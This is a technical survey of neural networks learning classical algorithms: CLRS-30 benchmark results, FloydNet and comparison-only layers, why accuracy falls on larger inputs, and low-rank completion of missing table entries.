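Insertion sort works through a list from left to right and moves each number leftwards past any larger ones. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the first three numbers are already in order, so the 3 moves past the 6 and then the 4, which gives 2, 3, 4, 6, 7.

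*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes how CLRS-30 turns this into a task for a GNN. Each number becomes a node, with an edge to every other node. A node starts with its number and its position in the list. An encoder turns these into vectors, a GNN called the processor updates the vectors in rounds, and a decoder converts the result into an answer. The answer is a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order. Here 7 should point to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 3 and 3 to 2, while 2, the smallest, points to itself. The hints include the same pointers as they stand after each step of insertion sort, and the positions the algorithm is working on.

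The score is the percentage of correct pointers over all test lists. (In some other tasks, the network marks or classifies nodes or edges instead.) This score can make a network look better than it is. If a network swaps two neighbouring numbers in the middle of a sorted list of 64, three pointers are wrong and 61 are right. A network that makes one such swap in every list therefore scores 95% but sorts no list correctly.

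*KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in the knapsack problem, which is not part of CLRS-30. On problems with 64 items and a weight limit of 64, the paper's best system scored 0.77 out of 1 on a per-item measure but never found a fully correct answer.

### The record since 2022

One of the original 2022 baselines, a message-passing GNN, already averaged 96.63% at the training size of 16 items, but networks did worse on larger inputs. Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues, who also showed that a single processor could learn all thirty algorithms, introduced Triplet-GMPNN, which averaged 80.04% at 64 items. G-ForgetNet, a 2024 model that discards its internal vectors between steps, raised that average to 82.89%. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, reached 88.41% by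 also training the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct its input. All three of these later models used hints.

Networks trained without hints initially scored lower than those trained with them. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) collects the earlier results. In 2023, Mahdavi and colleagues trained three kinds of processor without hints, and even choosing the best of the three for each task gave an average of only 63.24%. The same year, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova reached 86.00%, but on only 18 of the thirty tasks.

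The largest jump came in 2026 with FloydNet, a network that keeps a separate state for every pair of items. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report an average of 96.64%. Ten of the thirty scores in that average come from networks trained with hints, and the average without any hints is 94.81%. These networks trained on a continuous supply of new examples. With the benchmark's fixed training set, FloydNet averaged 90.13%.

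In November 2026, Mohsenvand reported higher averages for another network that keeps a state for every pair and was trained without hints. One configuration averaged 97.04% when trained separately on each task, and a single network trained on all thirty tasks averaged 97.20%.

| Model | Year | Hints in training | Average at 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet-GMPNN | 2022 | yes | 80.04% |
| Best of three processors | 2023 | no | 63.24% |
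| G-ForgetNet | 2024 | yes | 82.89% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | yes | 88.41% |
| FloydNet, as published | 2026 | on 10 tasks | 96.64% |
| FloydNet, no hints | 2026 | no | 94.81% |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task | 2026 | no | 97.04% |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks | 2026 | no | 97.20% |
| Mohsenvand, settings chosen by task | 2026 | no | 97.98% |

The 97.98% average in the last row should be read with more caution. It comes from the general network on 18 tasks and, on most of the other 12, from a version that handles numbers only by comparing them. Mohsenvand changed some of these settings after seeing results. With every setting as first registered, the average is 94.77%, below FloydNet's published score.

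The general network's lead over FloydNet is also narrow. With one network per task, it scored higher on 10 tasks, lower on 13, and the same on 7. On quickselect, which finds the median of a list, it scored 99.77% and FloydNet 80.33%. Without quickselect, FloydNet would have the higher average, 97.2% to 96.9%. Mohsenvand had also tested earlier designs on the official test inputs, which can inflate the final score. Any inflation seems small, because the network for all tasks averaged 97.06% on newly generated inputs.

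### Solved and unsolved algorithms

Averages of 97% come from many nearly perfect scores and a few poor ones. Mohsenvand's separately trained networks scored at least 99% on 22 algorithms and below 95% on five. The table lists those five, then some algorithms on which scores have risen sharply since 2022.

| Algorithm | Triplet-GMPNN | FloydNet, as published | FloydNet, no hints | Mohsenvand, one network per task |
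|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| Optimal search tree | 73.8% | 82.9% | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| Maximum subarray | 76.4% | 86.2% | 80.6% | 87.9% |
| Task scheduling | 87.3% | 91.1% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Strongly connected components | 43.4% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.6% |
| String matching (KMP) | 19.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Quickselect | 0.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 99.8% |
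| All-pairs shortest paths | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.7% |

Some of the remaining errors can be traced to the training graphs. In one task, the network must point each node to the representative of its strongly connected component, a set of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. When it erred, the network usually found the right component but chose the wrong representative from among the nodes with edges entering from outside the component. Small training graphs rarely contain components with several such nodes. When Mohsenvand added graphs that do, the comparison-only version's score rose from 90.0% to 98.2%. As with shortest paths, the original training graphs did not contain enough information to determine the correct rule, in this case the one for choosing a representative.

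The network failed at task scheduling because of how the deadlines were represented. In every training example, tasks with large deadlines belonged in the schedule, so the network learned to select any task with a large deadline. Longer schedules contain larger deadlines, so this rule stops working. Dividing each deadline by the number of tasks raised the score to 99.3%. This division is a feature map in the sense used earlier, and choosing it required finding the fault first.

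The optimal search tree task, which is to arrange keys in a tree so that frequent searches are short, is harder to fix. The textbook solution fills in a table using a two-line formula, which gradient descent did not find. Mohsenvand then listed 219,672 small programs and checked them against 200 training inputs. Six programs fitted, and all six were equivalent to the textbook method and correct on the entire test set. This shows that small examples can identify the algorithm, but only within a list that Mohsenvand had designed knowing the answer.

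The general network scores above 99% on string matching and segment intersection (deciding whether two line segments cross), but the comparison-only version fails at both. String matching requires a running count, which that version can't store. Segment intersection requires multiplying coordinates, but the comparison-only version scored just 44% even when given the product as an input.

### Beyond 64 items

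In 2023, Minder and colleagues introduced SALSA-CLRS, which extends some of the graph tasks to much larger graphs. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test, training on graphs with 16 nodes and testing on random graphs with 160. Each cell gives the percentage of nodes with correct answers, first for networks trained without hints and then for networks trained with them. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every node.

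| Task | FloydNet | PGN | GIN(E) | RecGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.5 / 99.6 | 99.3 / 95.1 | 99.5 / 99.3 |
| Depth-first search | 60.6 / 26.4 | 29.9 / 26.9 | 19.7 / 20.0 | 18.7 / 13.5 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 99.3 / 75.2 | 97.2 / 92.0 | 84.3 / 53.3 | 76.0 / 25.0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 97.6 / 38.9 | 84.6 / 75.6 | 77.6 / 49.5 | 66.6 / 25.7 |

FloydNet trained with hints was perfect on depth-first search at 64 nodes but correct on only about a quarter of nodes at 160. Without hints, its scores held up much better on the other three tasks. Yu and colleagues also tested some CLRS-30 tasks at sizes up to 256, where training without hints again generally worked better.

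Neural networks had more success with the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. FloydNet trained on problems with up to 100 cities and random distances between them. On problems with 101 to 200 cities, it found a shortest trip 99.8% of the time when allowed ten attempts, while Linkern, a standard search program, found one 38.8% of the time. Many of these problems have several equally short solutions. On a subset chosen to have fewer ties, FloydNet's success rate was 92.6%.

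Even a nearly perfect score on 64-node inputs is weak evidence of how well a network will do on 1,000-node inputs, partly because a larger answer has more pointers that could be wrong. If each pointer is right with probability 99.67%, independently of the others, a 64-node answer is completely right 81% of the time, but a 1,000-node answer only 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that the accuracy per pointer stays the same as inputs grow, which it often doesn't.

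Another reason is that the larger graphs don't require longer chains of steps, as in Xu and colleagues' shortest-path tests. In the official Bellman–Ford test, the longest correct route in each graph has only four to seven edges, so a network limited to routes of seven edges could get a perfect score. The training graphs can contain routes of up to 15 edges.

Mohsenvand tested longer chains on a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the start. For each town, the network had to name the previous town on the shortest route. Three copies of the general network, which average 99.67% on the official test, got 23%, 11% and 55% of the towns right after 71 rounds. Stopping each copy at its best round would have raised these scores to 54%, 62% and 89%. Every town that any copy got wrong after 71 rounds was at least 27 roads away. The comparison-only version got all 250 right, but it used a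 fixed rule to add up route lengths and did not have to learn the addition.

CLRS-Text, released in 2024, is a text version of the benchmark for language models. In November 2026, Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra eight problems from each of eight tasks at each size, without tools. Its answers were completely correct on all 64 problems with 16 items and on 63 of the 64 problems with 64 items. On the larger graph problems, it wrote 3,759 to 23,575 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Each prompt included two worked examples of the same size, and the model may have seen larger problems in training. The result therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra can carry out these algorithms, but not that it extrapolated from small inputs.

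### When hints help

Training with hints, which teach a network each step of an algorithm, has mixed effects on extrapolation. Hints could help because a network that learns the steps could repeat them for longer. At 64 items, they improved FloydNet's scores on six tasks, including depth-first search and all four dynamic programming tasks. However, FloydNet scored 94.5% on binary search without hints and 24.7% with them, and 96.2% on all-pairs shortest paths without hints and 64.2% with them.

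Predicting hints takes a lot of memory, so Yu and colleagues used 8 layers for the networks with hints and 32 to 80 for those without. The extra depth may account for part of the advantage of the networks without hints.

Another likely reason is that hints describe a procedure for a computer that does one thing at a time. Insertion sort moves numbers one after another, but a GNN can compare every pair of numbers at once. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard CLRS-30 model on insertion sort with hints and found that its error on the hints hardly fell. They also applied the decoder to the model's vectors after each round. For half of the 64 lists of 16 numbers, the vectors already gave the fully sorted list after four rounds, while insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The model had learned a faster method and made little use of the hints.

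Feeding hints back into the network may also cause errors to build up. The network's predicted hints usually become part of its input for the next round, so an early mistake can affect every later round. Larger inputs often need more rounds.

By contrast, Požgaj and colleagues found that hints helped on the knapsack problem. They trained on problems with at most 16 items and a weight limit of at most 16, and tested on problems with both at 32. A network trained on final answers alone solved no problem completely. A system trained on the intermediate tables solved 18%, or 51% when they also made one part insensitive to the scale of the items' values. This comparison is also flawed, because the system with hints splits the work between two networks and the baseline uses one.

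The strongest results with hints come from networks that must pass through the states the hints describe. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a second sorting network that forces each node into one of a few discrete states after every round. Trained on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128. Without an extra label for the state of the algorithm's inner loop, it failed even at length 16. A discrete network by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also depends on hints. Without them, it labelled only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs, a task that most recent models solve.

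Hints seem most useful when the architecture forces the network to follow the intended steps. If the network can bypass them, training on the final answers may work better.

### A state for every pair of items

FloydNet takes its name from the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. The algorithm keeps a distance d(i,k) for every pair and goes through the possible intermediate nodes j one at a time, setting

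d(i,k) = min [ d(i,k), d(i,j) + d(j,k) ].

FloydNet keeps a vector r(i,k) for every ordered pair instead of a distance. Leaving out some normalisation, one layer first computes

r(i,k) + W · Σ αⱼ · ( A·r(i,j) + B·r(j,k) ), summed over all items j,

and then passes each pair's result through a small MLP. Training sets the matrices W, A and B. The weights αⱼ are positive, sum to 1 and depend on how well each candidate matches the current r(i,k). This is the attention mechanism of language models applied to pairs, with every intermediate item considered at once.

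FloydNet shares with Floyd–Warshall the pattern of combining a fact about i and j with a fact about j and k. This is a looser algorithmic alignment than the minimum that Xu and colleagues built into their GNN for shortest paths. FloydNet has no built-in minimum or addition of distances, and a weighted average acts like a minimum only if almost all the weight falls on the best candidate. Many other algorithms combine facts in the same way. For example, the number of operations needed to multiply a chain of matrices depends on the number needed for each of the two parts on either side of a split.

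Mohsenvand tested how much the pairs matter by giving the comparison-only design one state per item rather than one per pair. The average score across all 30 tasks fell from 98.4% to 76.8%, though the higher figure includes some built-in arithmetic on six graph tasks. On 12 tasks, including sorting and single-source shortest paths, the two versions scored within half a point of each other. On the other 18, the average fell from 97.4% to 61.3%. The comparison used a single training run, but the gap is large, and it appears on tasks such as all-pairs shortest paths and dynamic programming, where the algorithm combines facts about pairs.

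A state for every pair of nodes isn't enough by itself. The Edge Transformer, which also has one, averaged 80.13% in 2024, about the same as Triplet-GMPNN. Training data also made a large difference. FloydNet's score on KMP string matching rose from 27% with the fixed training set to 99% with a continuous supply of new examples.

The design also requires a lot of computation. Each layer processes every pair of items with every possible intermediate item, which means 262,144 combinations for 64 items and a billion for 1,000.

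## Why accuracy falls as inputs grow, and how this has been prevented

A network that finds the largest of 16 numbers can fail on 16,000 numbers, even if every number lies in its training range. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, trained a small network on sets of at most 16 items. Each item had a class and a priority, and the network had to name the class of the highest-priority item. It was right on 98.6% of sets of 16, 53.8% of sets of 1,024 and 12.4% of sets of 16,384. With ten classes, guessing would score about 10%.

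### Attention spreads over more items

The network picks out an item by softmax attention, the mechanism that language models use. Each item k gets a score sₖ and a weight

e^(sₖ/T) / ( e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T) ),

and the output is the average of the items' vectors under these weights. T is a positive constant called the temperature. Suppose that T is 1 and the right item scores g more than each of the others. Its weight is then

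1 / ( 1 + (n − 1)·e^(−g) ).

A realistic value of g comes from Veličković and colleagues, who measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, as it processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.69 across the model's attention heads. With g at that value, the right item gets 95% of the weight among 16 items but only 1.8% among 16,384, because the tiny weights on the wrong items add up to the other 98%.

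Solving for g shows what it would take to keep a weight of at least p:

g/T ≥ ln(n − 1) + ln( p/(1 − p) ).

A weight of 95% requires a gap of 5.65 with 16 items and 12.65 with 16,384. To maintain that weight, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the number of items, or the temperature must fall to match.

A network made of ordinary feedforward and softmax attention layers can't keep meeting this requirement as inputs grow if they come from a finite vocabulary. Veličković and colleagues prove this by starting from the fact that a finite set of input vectors fits inside a bounded region. Feedforward layers are continuous, so they map that region to another bounded one, and attention layers only take averages, which stay inside it. The scores therefore differ by at most some fixed δ, however long the input, so no attention weight can exceed e^(δ/T)/n.

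The theorem doesn't give the input size at which this starts to matter. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and with a gap that large, the right item would still get half the weight among 2.6 million others.

Mohsenvand isolated the effect from learning error by setting a layer's weights by hand. The task was to decide whether any two cards on a table complete a valid triple with a card in hand, as in the game SET. A temperature tuned for 8 cards (28 pairs) gave wrong answers at 48 cards (1,128 pairs) and above. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of pairs rose gave correct answers at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

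In a trained network, changing the temperature helps less. Veličković and colleagues lowered it whenever the weights were too spread out, and accuracy on sets of 1,024 rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

### Errors too small to matter in training

At a temperature of zero, all the weight goes to the item with the highest score instead of spreading across the others. This is useful only if that item is the right one.

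The two highest of 16 random priorities between 0 and 1 differ by 0.059 on average, while the two highest of 4,096 differ by 0.00024. Mohsenvand trained 20 networks on the same task and found that the scores they gave items depended slightly on class as well as priority. Class shifted an item's score by as much as a change in priority of between 0.0019 and 0.006 would. This shift rarely changes which of 16 items scores highest, so training does little to remove it, but it is many times the average gap among 4,096.

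Setting the temperature to zero raised accuracy on sets of 4,096 from 17.6% to only 36.3%. The offsets alone predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. These networks were up to 18.5 percentage points less accurate than the original ones, so the experiment identifies a cause of failure but doesn't measure how much it lowers accuracy in the original network.

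Errors can also build up when a network repeats a step. For depth-first search, Mohsenvand measured the margin between the network's score for the correct answer at a node and its highest score for a wrong one. A negative margin means a wrong answer. The margin was about 15 at depths that occurred in training, but fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 at greater depths. The same kind of network got most of the distant towns wrong on the 250-town map, and its internal vectors were still changing by about 1.5% per round after 80 rounds.

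Extra rounds bring in information from farther away, but they can also add errors. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (Wang, Luo and Wang, 2026) points out that a correct answer after the usual number of rounds doesn't show that the network has learned the right step. Whether errors accumulate depends on the task. In one of the paper's examples, each node repeatedly adds α times the average of its neighbours to (1 − α) times a fixed input. With α = 0.9, an error shrinks to a tenth of its size in 22 rounds. In Bellman–Ford, an error in one node's distance carries over in full to nodes farther along the route.

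Wang and colleagues correct for this by freezing the trained step and adding a small controller that adjusts the vectors between rounds. The controller needs labelled graphs of intermediate size, so it helps only when someone can label problems somewhat harder than the original ones.

### Larger graphs have different neighbourhoods

In a random graph where any two nodes are joined with probability 0.1, nearly every node has between 70 and 130 neighbours if the graph has 1,000 nodes. With 2,000 nodes, the range is about 160 to 240. If a GNN is trained on the smaller graphs, nearly every node in the larger ones has more neighbours than any node in its training data.

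*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) describes such differences using d-patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature. Its d-pattern is its (d − 1)-pattern together with the number of neighbours that have each (d − 1)-pattern. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern is the number of neighbours, and the 2-pattern adds how many neighbours each of those neighbours has.

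A GNN with d rounds must give the same output to nodes with the same d-pattern. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a GNN with d + 2 layers can give any chosen output to each pattern in a finite set. So if every large graph contains a pattern missing from the small ones, some GNN solves the task perfectly on the small graphs and has an arbitrarily large error on all the large ones. Similarly, the functions x and x + c·max(0, x − 1) are equal up to x = 1, but can differ by any amount beyond it, depending on c.

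The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist. For the simple task of counting edges, the same paper also proves that training a one-layer GNN on graphs that vary too little leads to a bad solution with probability 1.

Suppose a network counts a graph's edges by computing a·(number of nodes) + c·(sum of all neighbour counts), and every node in the training graphs has three neighbours. Any a and c with a + 3c = 1.5 fit the training data perfectly, but only a = 0 and c = 0.5 give the right count for all graphs. Choosing the smallest a² + c² gives a = 0.15 and c = 0.45, which undercounts the edges of a complete graph of 100 nodes by about 10%. Yehudai and colleagues show that, in general, the correct solution has neither the smallest L1 nor the smallest L2 norm, so the L1 penalty that worked for shortest paths isn't reliable here.

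In experiments, accuracy on large graphs fell as their patterns became less like those in small graphs. Training the network to recognise patterns in large graphs raised classification accuracy on real datasets by 4% on average. The gain is small, but the method doesn't need labels for the large graphs.

The neighbourhoods in a larger graph can still be familiar. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% in accuracy when they assigned nodes to communities in graphs of up to 700 nodes. But a standard GNN that had learned to count triangles on the small graphs failed on the large ones.

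Later research has proposed other statistics that might predict such failures. The survey *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) mentions work on biological graphs that attributes errors on graphs two to ten times the training size to changes in features such as average cycle length. Nobody has established this outside biology, and the survey lists which statistics matter as an open question.

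### Premature floods

Breadth-first search starts at one node and, at each step, reaches the neighbours of the nodes it has already reached. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a recurrent GNN, which carries internal vectors from step to step, on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes. They tested it on chains of 64 tightly connected groups of 16 nodes each.

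In 6 of 23 training runs, the network followed the search exactly at first, then marked nodes as reached long before the search got to them. One network made its first error at step 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes by step 17. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood.

All six networks reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. They could do so because 99% of those graphs are at most five steps deep. After step five, only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes remained unreached, so "everything is reached" was almost always the correct hint. Training therefore does not penalize a network whose vectors drift towards that answer.

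The drift depended on the number of neighbours of each node, an input that breadth-first search doesn't need. Every node in the test chains had at least 15 neighbours, but only one training node had that many. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set this input to the equivalent of 13 neighbours at every node, one of the networks flooded after 48 steps. It flooded after 16 steps at 15 neighbours and after 2 steps at 24. Depth alone was not the cause, because the six networks handled long chains of smaller groups perfectly.

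Any one of three changes eliminated all of this network's failures: holding the neighbour input at a typical value during testing, training the network without that input, or adding 200 densely connected graphs to the training set. Erasing the carried vectors every four steps repaired five of the six networks, and the sixth had already flooded by step five.

Blocking gradients between steps during training also gave no floods in 23 runs. With so few runs, the difference from six floods is not statistically reliable after accounting for the number of comparisons. Blocking gradients also did not protect against failure in general, since 10 of 23 runs still failed when the network summed neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them.

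Dropping the neighbour input does not always prevent flooding either. Two GNNs supplied with the SALSA-CLRS benchmark never receive that input, yet 3 of 7 runs of one and 1 of 10 runs of the other flooded. Flooding began at nearly the same step on sparse mazes and dense chains, which suggests a different cause, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not identify it. Such failures mostly go unseen in the benchmark's usual tests because the search ends before they appear.

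The study recommends testing on deep graphs and checking whether any input or sum goes beyond its usual training range on larger graphs. The range check needs no labels and would have caught the neighbour input. However, the study covers only one algorithm.

### Rounding the state or discarding it

Forcing each node into one of a few permitted states after every step can stop errors from building up. An error then disappears unless it is large enough to select the wrong state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova combined this with hard attention, which takes the message of a single neighbour instead of an average. Mylonas and Spyropoulos report that the resulting networks were perfect on larger inputs for several graph algorithms.

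The sorting network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, which sorted every test list of 128 numbers after training on 16, works in a similar way. Its states mark which number the algorithm is inserting, which number is to its left and where the sorted part ends. The network only determines how these roles change and whether two neighbouring numbers swap places. The numbers move without arithmetic, so they stay exact. However, defining and labelling the roles requires knowing the algorithm. Rounding alone may not help much. Mohsenvand cites work by Mahdavi and colleagues that found no gain from rounding the carried state to discrete codes.

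A network can also prevent drift by discarding its vectors after every step, as G-ForgetNet does. This loses nothing essential if the algorithm's current state determines the next one. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a version of their network that carried no vectors between steps, and it was perfect on the deep chains and mazes in all 23 runs. On shallow random graphs with 800 nodes, however, it got only 69% of nodes right, because the neighbour input was again unusually large and the network can respond wrongly to unfamiliar input even within a single step.

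### A layer that passes on only comparisons

The comparison-only network that Mohsenvand tested on CLRS-30 combines several of these ideas. Its design is based on how the softmax sum behaves as the temperature falls. With scores of 3, 3 and 2 and a temperature of 0.1, the sum is 2e³⁰ + e²⁰, and the last term is only about 1/44,000 of the total. In the limit, only the highest score and the number of items that share it matter. The layer computes such quantities directly.

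1. Every ordered pair of items (i, j) has a vector, built from the input.
2. For each third item k, the layer applies one learned yes-or-no test to the pair (i, k) and another to (k, j). Item k qualifies if both tests pass.
3. The layer counts the qualifying items, which gives an exact whole number however many items there are.
4. It compares two such counts, made with different tests, and keeps only two bits: whether the first is larger and whether they are equal. Other parts of the layer record whether any item qualified at all.
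5. Numbers such as priorities never enter the vectors. The layer stores them exactly and passes on only the results of comparing them.
6. It discards the vectors, rebuilds them from the input and the bits, and repeats the process. On most tasks it stops when nothing changes.

On a road map, for example, the tests could be "a road joins i and k" and "a road joins k and j". If any k passes both tests, a route of two roads joins i and j. Tests in the next round can use that bit to find routes of up to four roads.

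A yes-or-no test has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Training therefore computes the output with the exact test but adjusts the weights using the slope of a smooth curve.

Numbers enter the network only through comparisons, so any change that preserves their order leaves the answer the same, such as multiplying every number in a sorting task by 4 or cubing it. Mohsenvand proved this and checked it on 41 trained networks, where such changes altered none of 5.3 million answers. Numbers far outside the training range therefore produce the same bits as numbers inside it that are in the same order, much as the sine map brings large angles back into range.

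To find the highest-priority item, the layer counts how many other items outrank each one and picks the item with a count of zero. Ten networks with this layer, trained on sets of at most 16 items, each scored 99.95% or better at every size tested, up to 16,384. The few errors occurred when the two highest priorities were equal at the computer's precision.

A second network made the same comparisons but used a soft count, in which each rival contributes a fraction between 0 and 1. Its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When an exact count replaced the soft one, the same weights were at least 99.96% accurate without further training. The network had learned which rivals to count, but small errors in thousands of fractions had added up to a wrong count.

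As with Xu and colleagues' GNNs for shortest paths, the designer supplied the hard step. Here the layer receives the result of each comparison between priorities and only has to learn to use it, so it has far less to learn than the original softmax network did.

The discrete design also makes some trained networks simple enough to prove correct. In one experiment, a language model read sentences about who was whose parent, and the layer had to decide whether one person was another's ancestor. The layer trained on texts of at most 16 sentences. When the language model had 7 billion parameters, the layer answered every test question correctly in texts of up to 1,000 sentences, in all six runs. The language model alone answered 44% correctly at that length.

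A layer trained on this kind of task passes on so few bits that a finite table describes its behaviour completely. Mohsenvand could therefore check by computer that the layer never wrongly answers yes and finds every chain of relations in time, whatever the length. All 23 layers that had learned their task passed, and five that had not learned it failed, including one that had answered 3,000 random tests correctly when allowed unlimited rounds. The proofs assume that the language model reads the sentences correctly and that the text contains no circular relations, such as a person who is their own ancestor.

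### Which constraint problems it can decide

Mohsenvand also determined which constraint problems such a layer can decide at every size. A constraint problem asks whether variables can take values that satisfy a list of conditions. A class of these problems has bounded width if checking small groups of variables for consistency is always enough to determine whether a solution exists. When each condition involves two variables, a layer that is given no numbering of the variables can decide every problem in a class if and only if the class has bounded width. The same holds for conditions on more variables if each condition also counts as an item.

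In 2-SAT, which has bounded width, the variables are true or false and each condition has the form "x or y", where either part may be negated. The condition "not x or z" means that x implies z. For each pair of variables, the layer can record which combinations of values it has ruled out. If x implies z and z implies not y, then x and y can't both be true, because x rules out a false z and y rules out a true one. The layer finds this by testing z as the third item. A problem has no solution if some variable implies its negation and is also implied by it. Each round can join two chains of implications, so a contradiction 500 steps long takes nine rounds.

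A parity equation requires either an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. For example, suppose each of the twelve edges of a cube is a variable. One corner must have an odd number of true edges, and the other seven must have an even number, so the eight counts must add up to an odd number. But each edge belongs to two corners, which makes the total even, so no solution exists. Any seven of the eight conditions can still hold together, and checking three variables at a time never reveals the contradiction.

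Atserias, Bulatov and Dawar showed in 2009 how to construct such systems so that no method that compares a fixed number of variables at a time can separate the solvable ones from the unsolvable ones. No choice of weights lets the layer overcome this limit. An ordinary program, however, can solve the equations quickly by elimination.

The experiments agreed with the theorem. After training on 2-SAT problems with at most 16 variables, the layer was right on every 500-variable problem in two of three runs and got one wrong in the third. The hardest of these problems contained contradictions at least 256 steps deep, compared with at most 16 in training. Layers with random weights gave identical outputs for the solvable and unsolvable systems of parity equations.

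The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In an earlier 2-SAT run with more rounds per problem and a higher learning rate, the layer learned a rule that fitted small problems well but found contradictions only up to about 24 to 31 steps deep. It scored 55% at 500 variables, where guessing scores 50%. Mohsenvand got the better rule by allowing so few rounds in training that the layer had to join long chains.

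The layer also requires a lot of computation because, like FloydNet, it combines every pair of items with each remaining item. Even finding the highest of 16,384 priorities takes about 268 million comparisons, while an ordinary program needs 16,383. Depth-first search requires more rounds as the graph grows, unless every problem with an efficient algorithm also has a fast parallel algorithm.

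## Predicting unseen combinations from low-rank structure

Predicting the answer for an unseen combination, such as the heavy parcel sent abroad, is like filling a gap in a table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

Suppose each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The second column is then a multiple of the first. The entries in the first row are 1 and 2, so the second column is twice the first, and the missing entry must be twice 3, or 6.

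Such a table has rank one. In general, a table's rank is the smallest number r for which every entry is a sum of r products of this kind. Every two-by-two table has rank at most two, so assuming this here would rule nothing out.

The calculation 2 × 3 / 1 divides by the top-left entry, so it fails if that entry is zero. For example, if the first row is 0, 0 and the second row starts with 3, the first row's number can be 0, and the table has rank one whatever the fourth entry is. The rank-one assumption then holds without determining the missing entry.

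### A missing block

The same method works when a whole block is missing. Let A be the known corner, B the block to its right, C the block below it and D the missing block. If A is invertible and the whole table has the same rank as A, then

D = C A⁻¹ B.

*Minimal Rank Completions for Overlapping Blocks* (Epperly, Govindarajan and Chandrasekaran, 2021) gives a short proof that D must equal C A⁻¹ B if the full matrix has the same rank as A. Subtracting C A⁻¹ times the top rows [A B] from the bottom rows [C D] turns C into zeros and D into D − C A⁻¹ B, without changing the rank. If D − C A⁻¹ B had any nonzero entry, the rank would be higher than that of A.

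For example, suppose a courier charges each destination a fixed fee plus a price per kilogram. The table of prices then has rank two.

| Weight | Home | Neighbouring country | Overseas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 kg | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 20 kg | 43 | 64 | ? |

For light parcels, the overseas price is the sum of the other two, so the missing price is 43 + 64 = 107. For this step, prices don't need to rise linearly with weight, but the courier must have sent 20 kg parcels to two destinations. If it had sent them only within the home country, the corner would contain just 5 and 7, and its rank would be one, too low to determine the missing price.

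The formula can also magnify small errors. If the overseas price for 2 kg were 17.5 instead of 17, the prediction would rise from 107 to 116.5. This happens because the two rows of the corner are nearly proportional, so the corner is close to rank one.

*Structured Matrix Completion with Applications to Genomic Data Integration* (Cai, Cai and Zhang, 2015) addresses this by discarding directions in which the corner is too weak to invert safely. They applied the method to ovarian cancer studies, some of which had measured both gene expression and microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), while others had measured only gene expression. Filling in the missing block of microRNA data made predictions of survival more accurate.

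A general preference for simple tables isn't enough to predict missing entries correctly. A standard method for entries missing at random picks the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, a continuous stand-in for rank. For the table with 1, 2 and 3, this gives 1 instead of 6. Cai and colleagues derive a similar failure for a 100-by-100 table in which every entry is 1. When only 10 rows and 10 columns are known, the method fills in the remaining entries with 0.11.

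### From tables to learned vectors

A bilinear predictor extends this idea to inputs such as images or continuous measurements. One network turns the first part of the input, x, into a vector f(x), and another turns the second part, y, into a vector g(y). The prediction is their inner product, f(x)·g(y). CLIP uses such inner products to match images with captions. The number of dimensions the vectors need corresponds to the rank.

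Simchowitz and colleagues give conditions under which such a predictor is accurate on unseen combinations:

- **The same rule holds everywhere.** In training and testing alike, the average label for a pair is the inner product of two true vectors, f\*(x) and g\*(y).
- **Training covers three blocks.** The values of x fall into two groups, and so do the values of y. Three of the four pairings of groups have a bounded density ratio relative to the training data. The fourth may be missing.
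- **The fourth block contains no new directions.** The true vectors in the second group of x vary only in directions that the first group also covers, and not too much more strongly. The same goes for y.

The last condition corresponds to requiring the known corner to have the same rank as the whole matrix. Simchowitz and colleagues show why this is necessary with a task in which the true answer is 1 in the three covered blocks and 1 + γ² in the fourth. A predictor that always outputs 1 has no training error, but when γ = 3, the true answer in the fourth block is 10.

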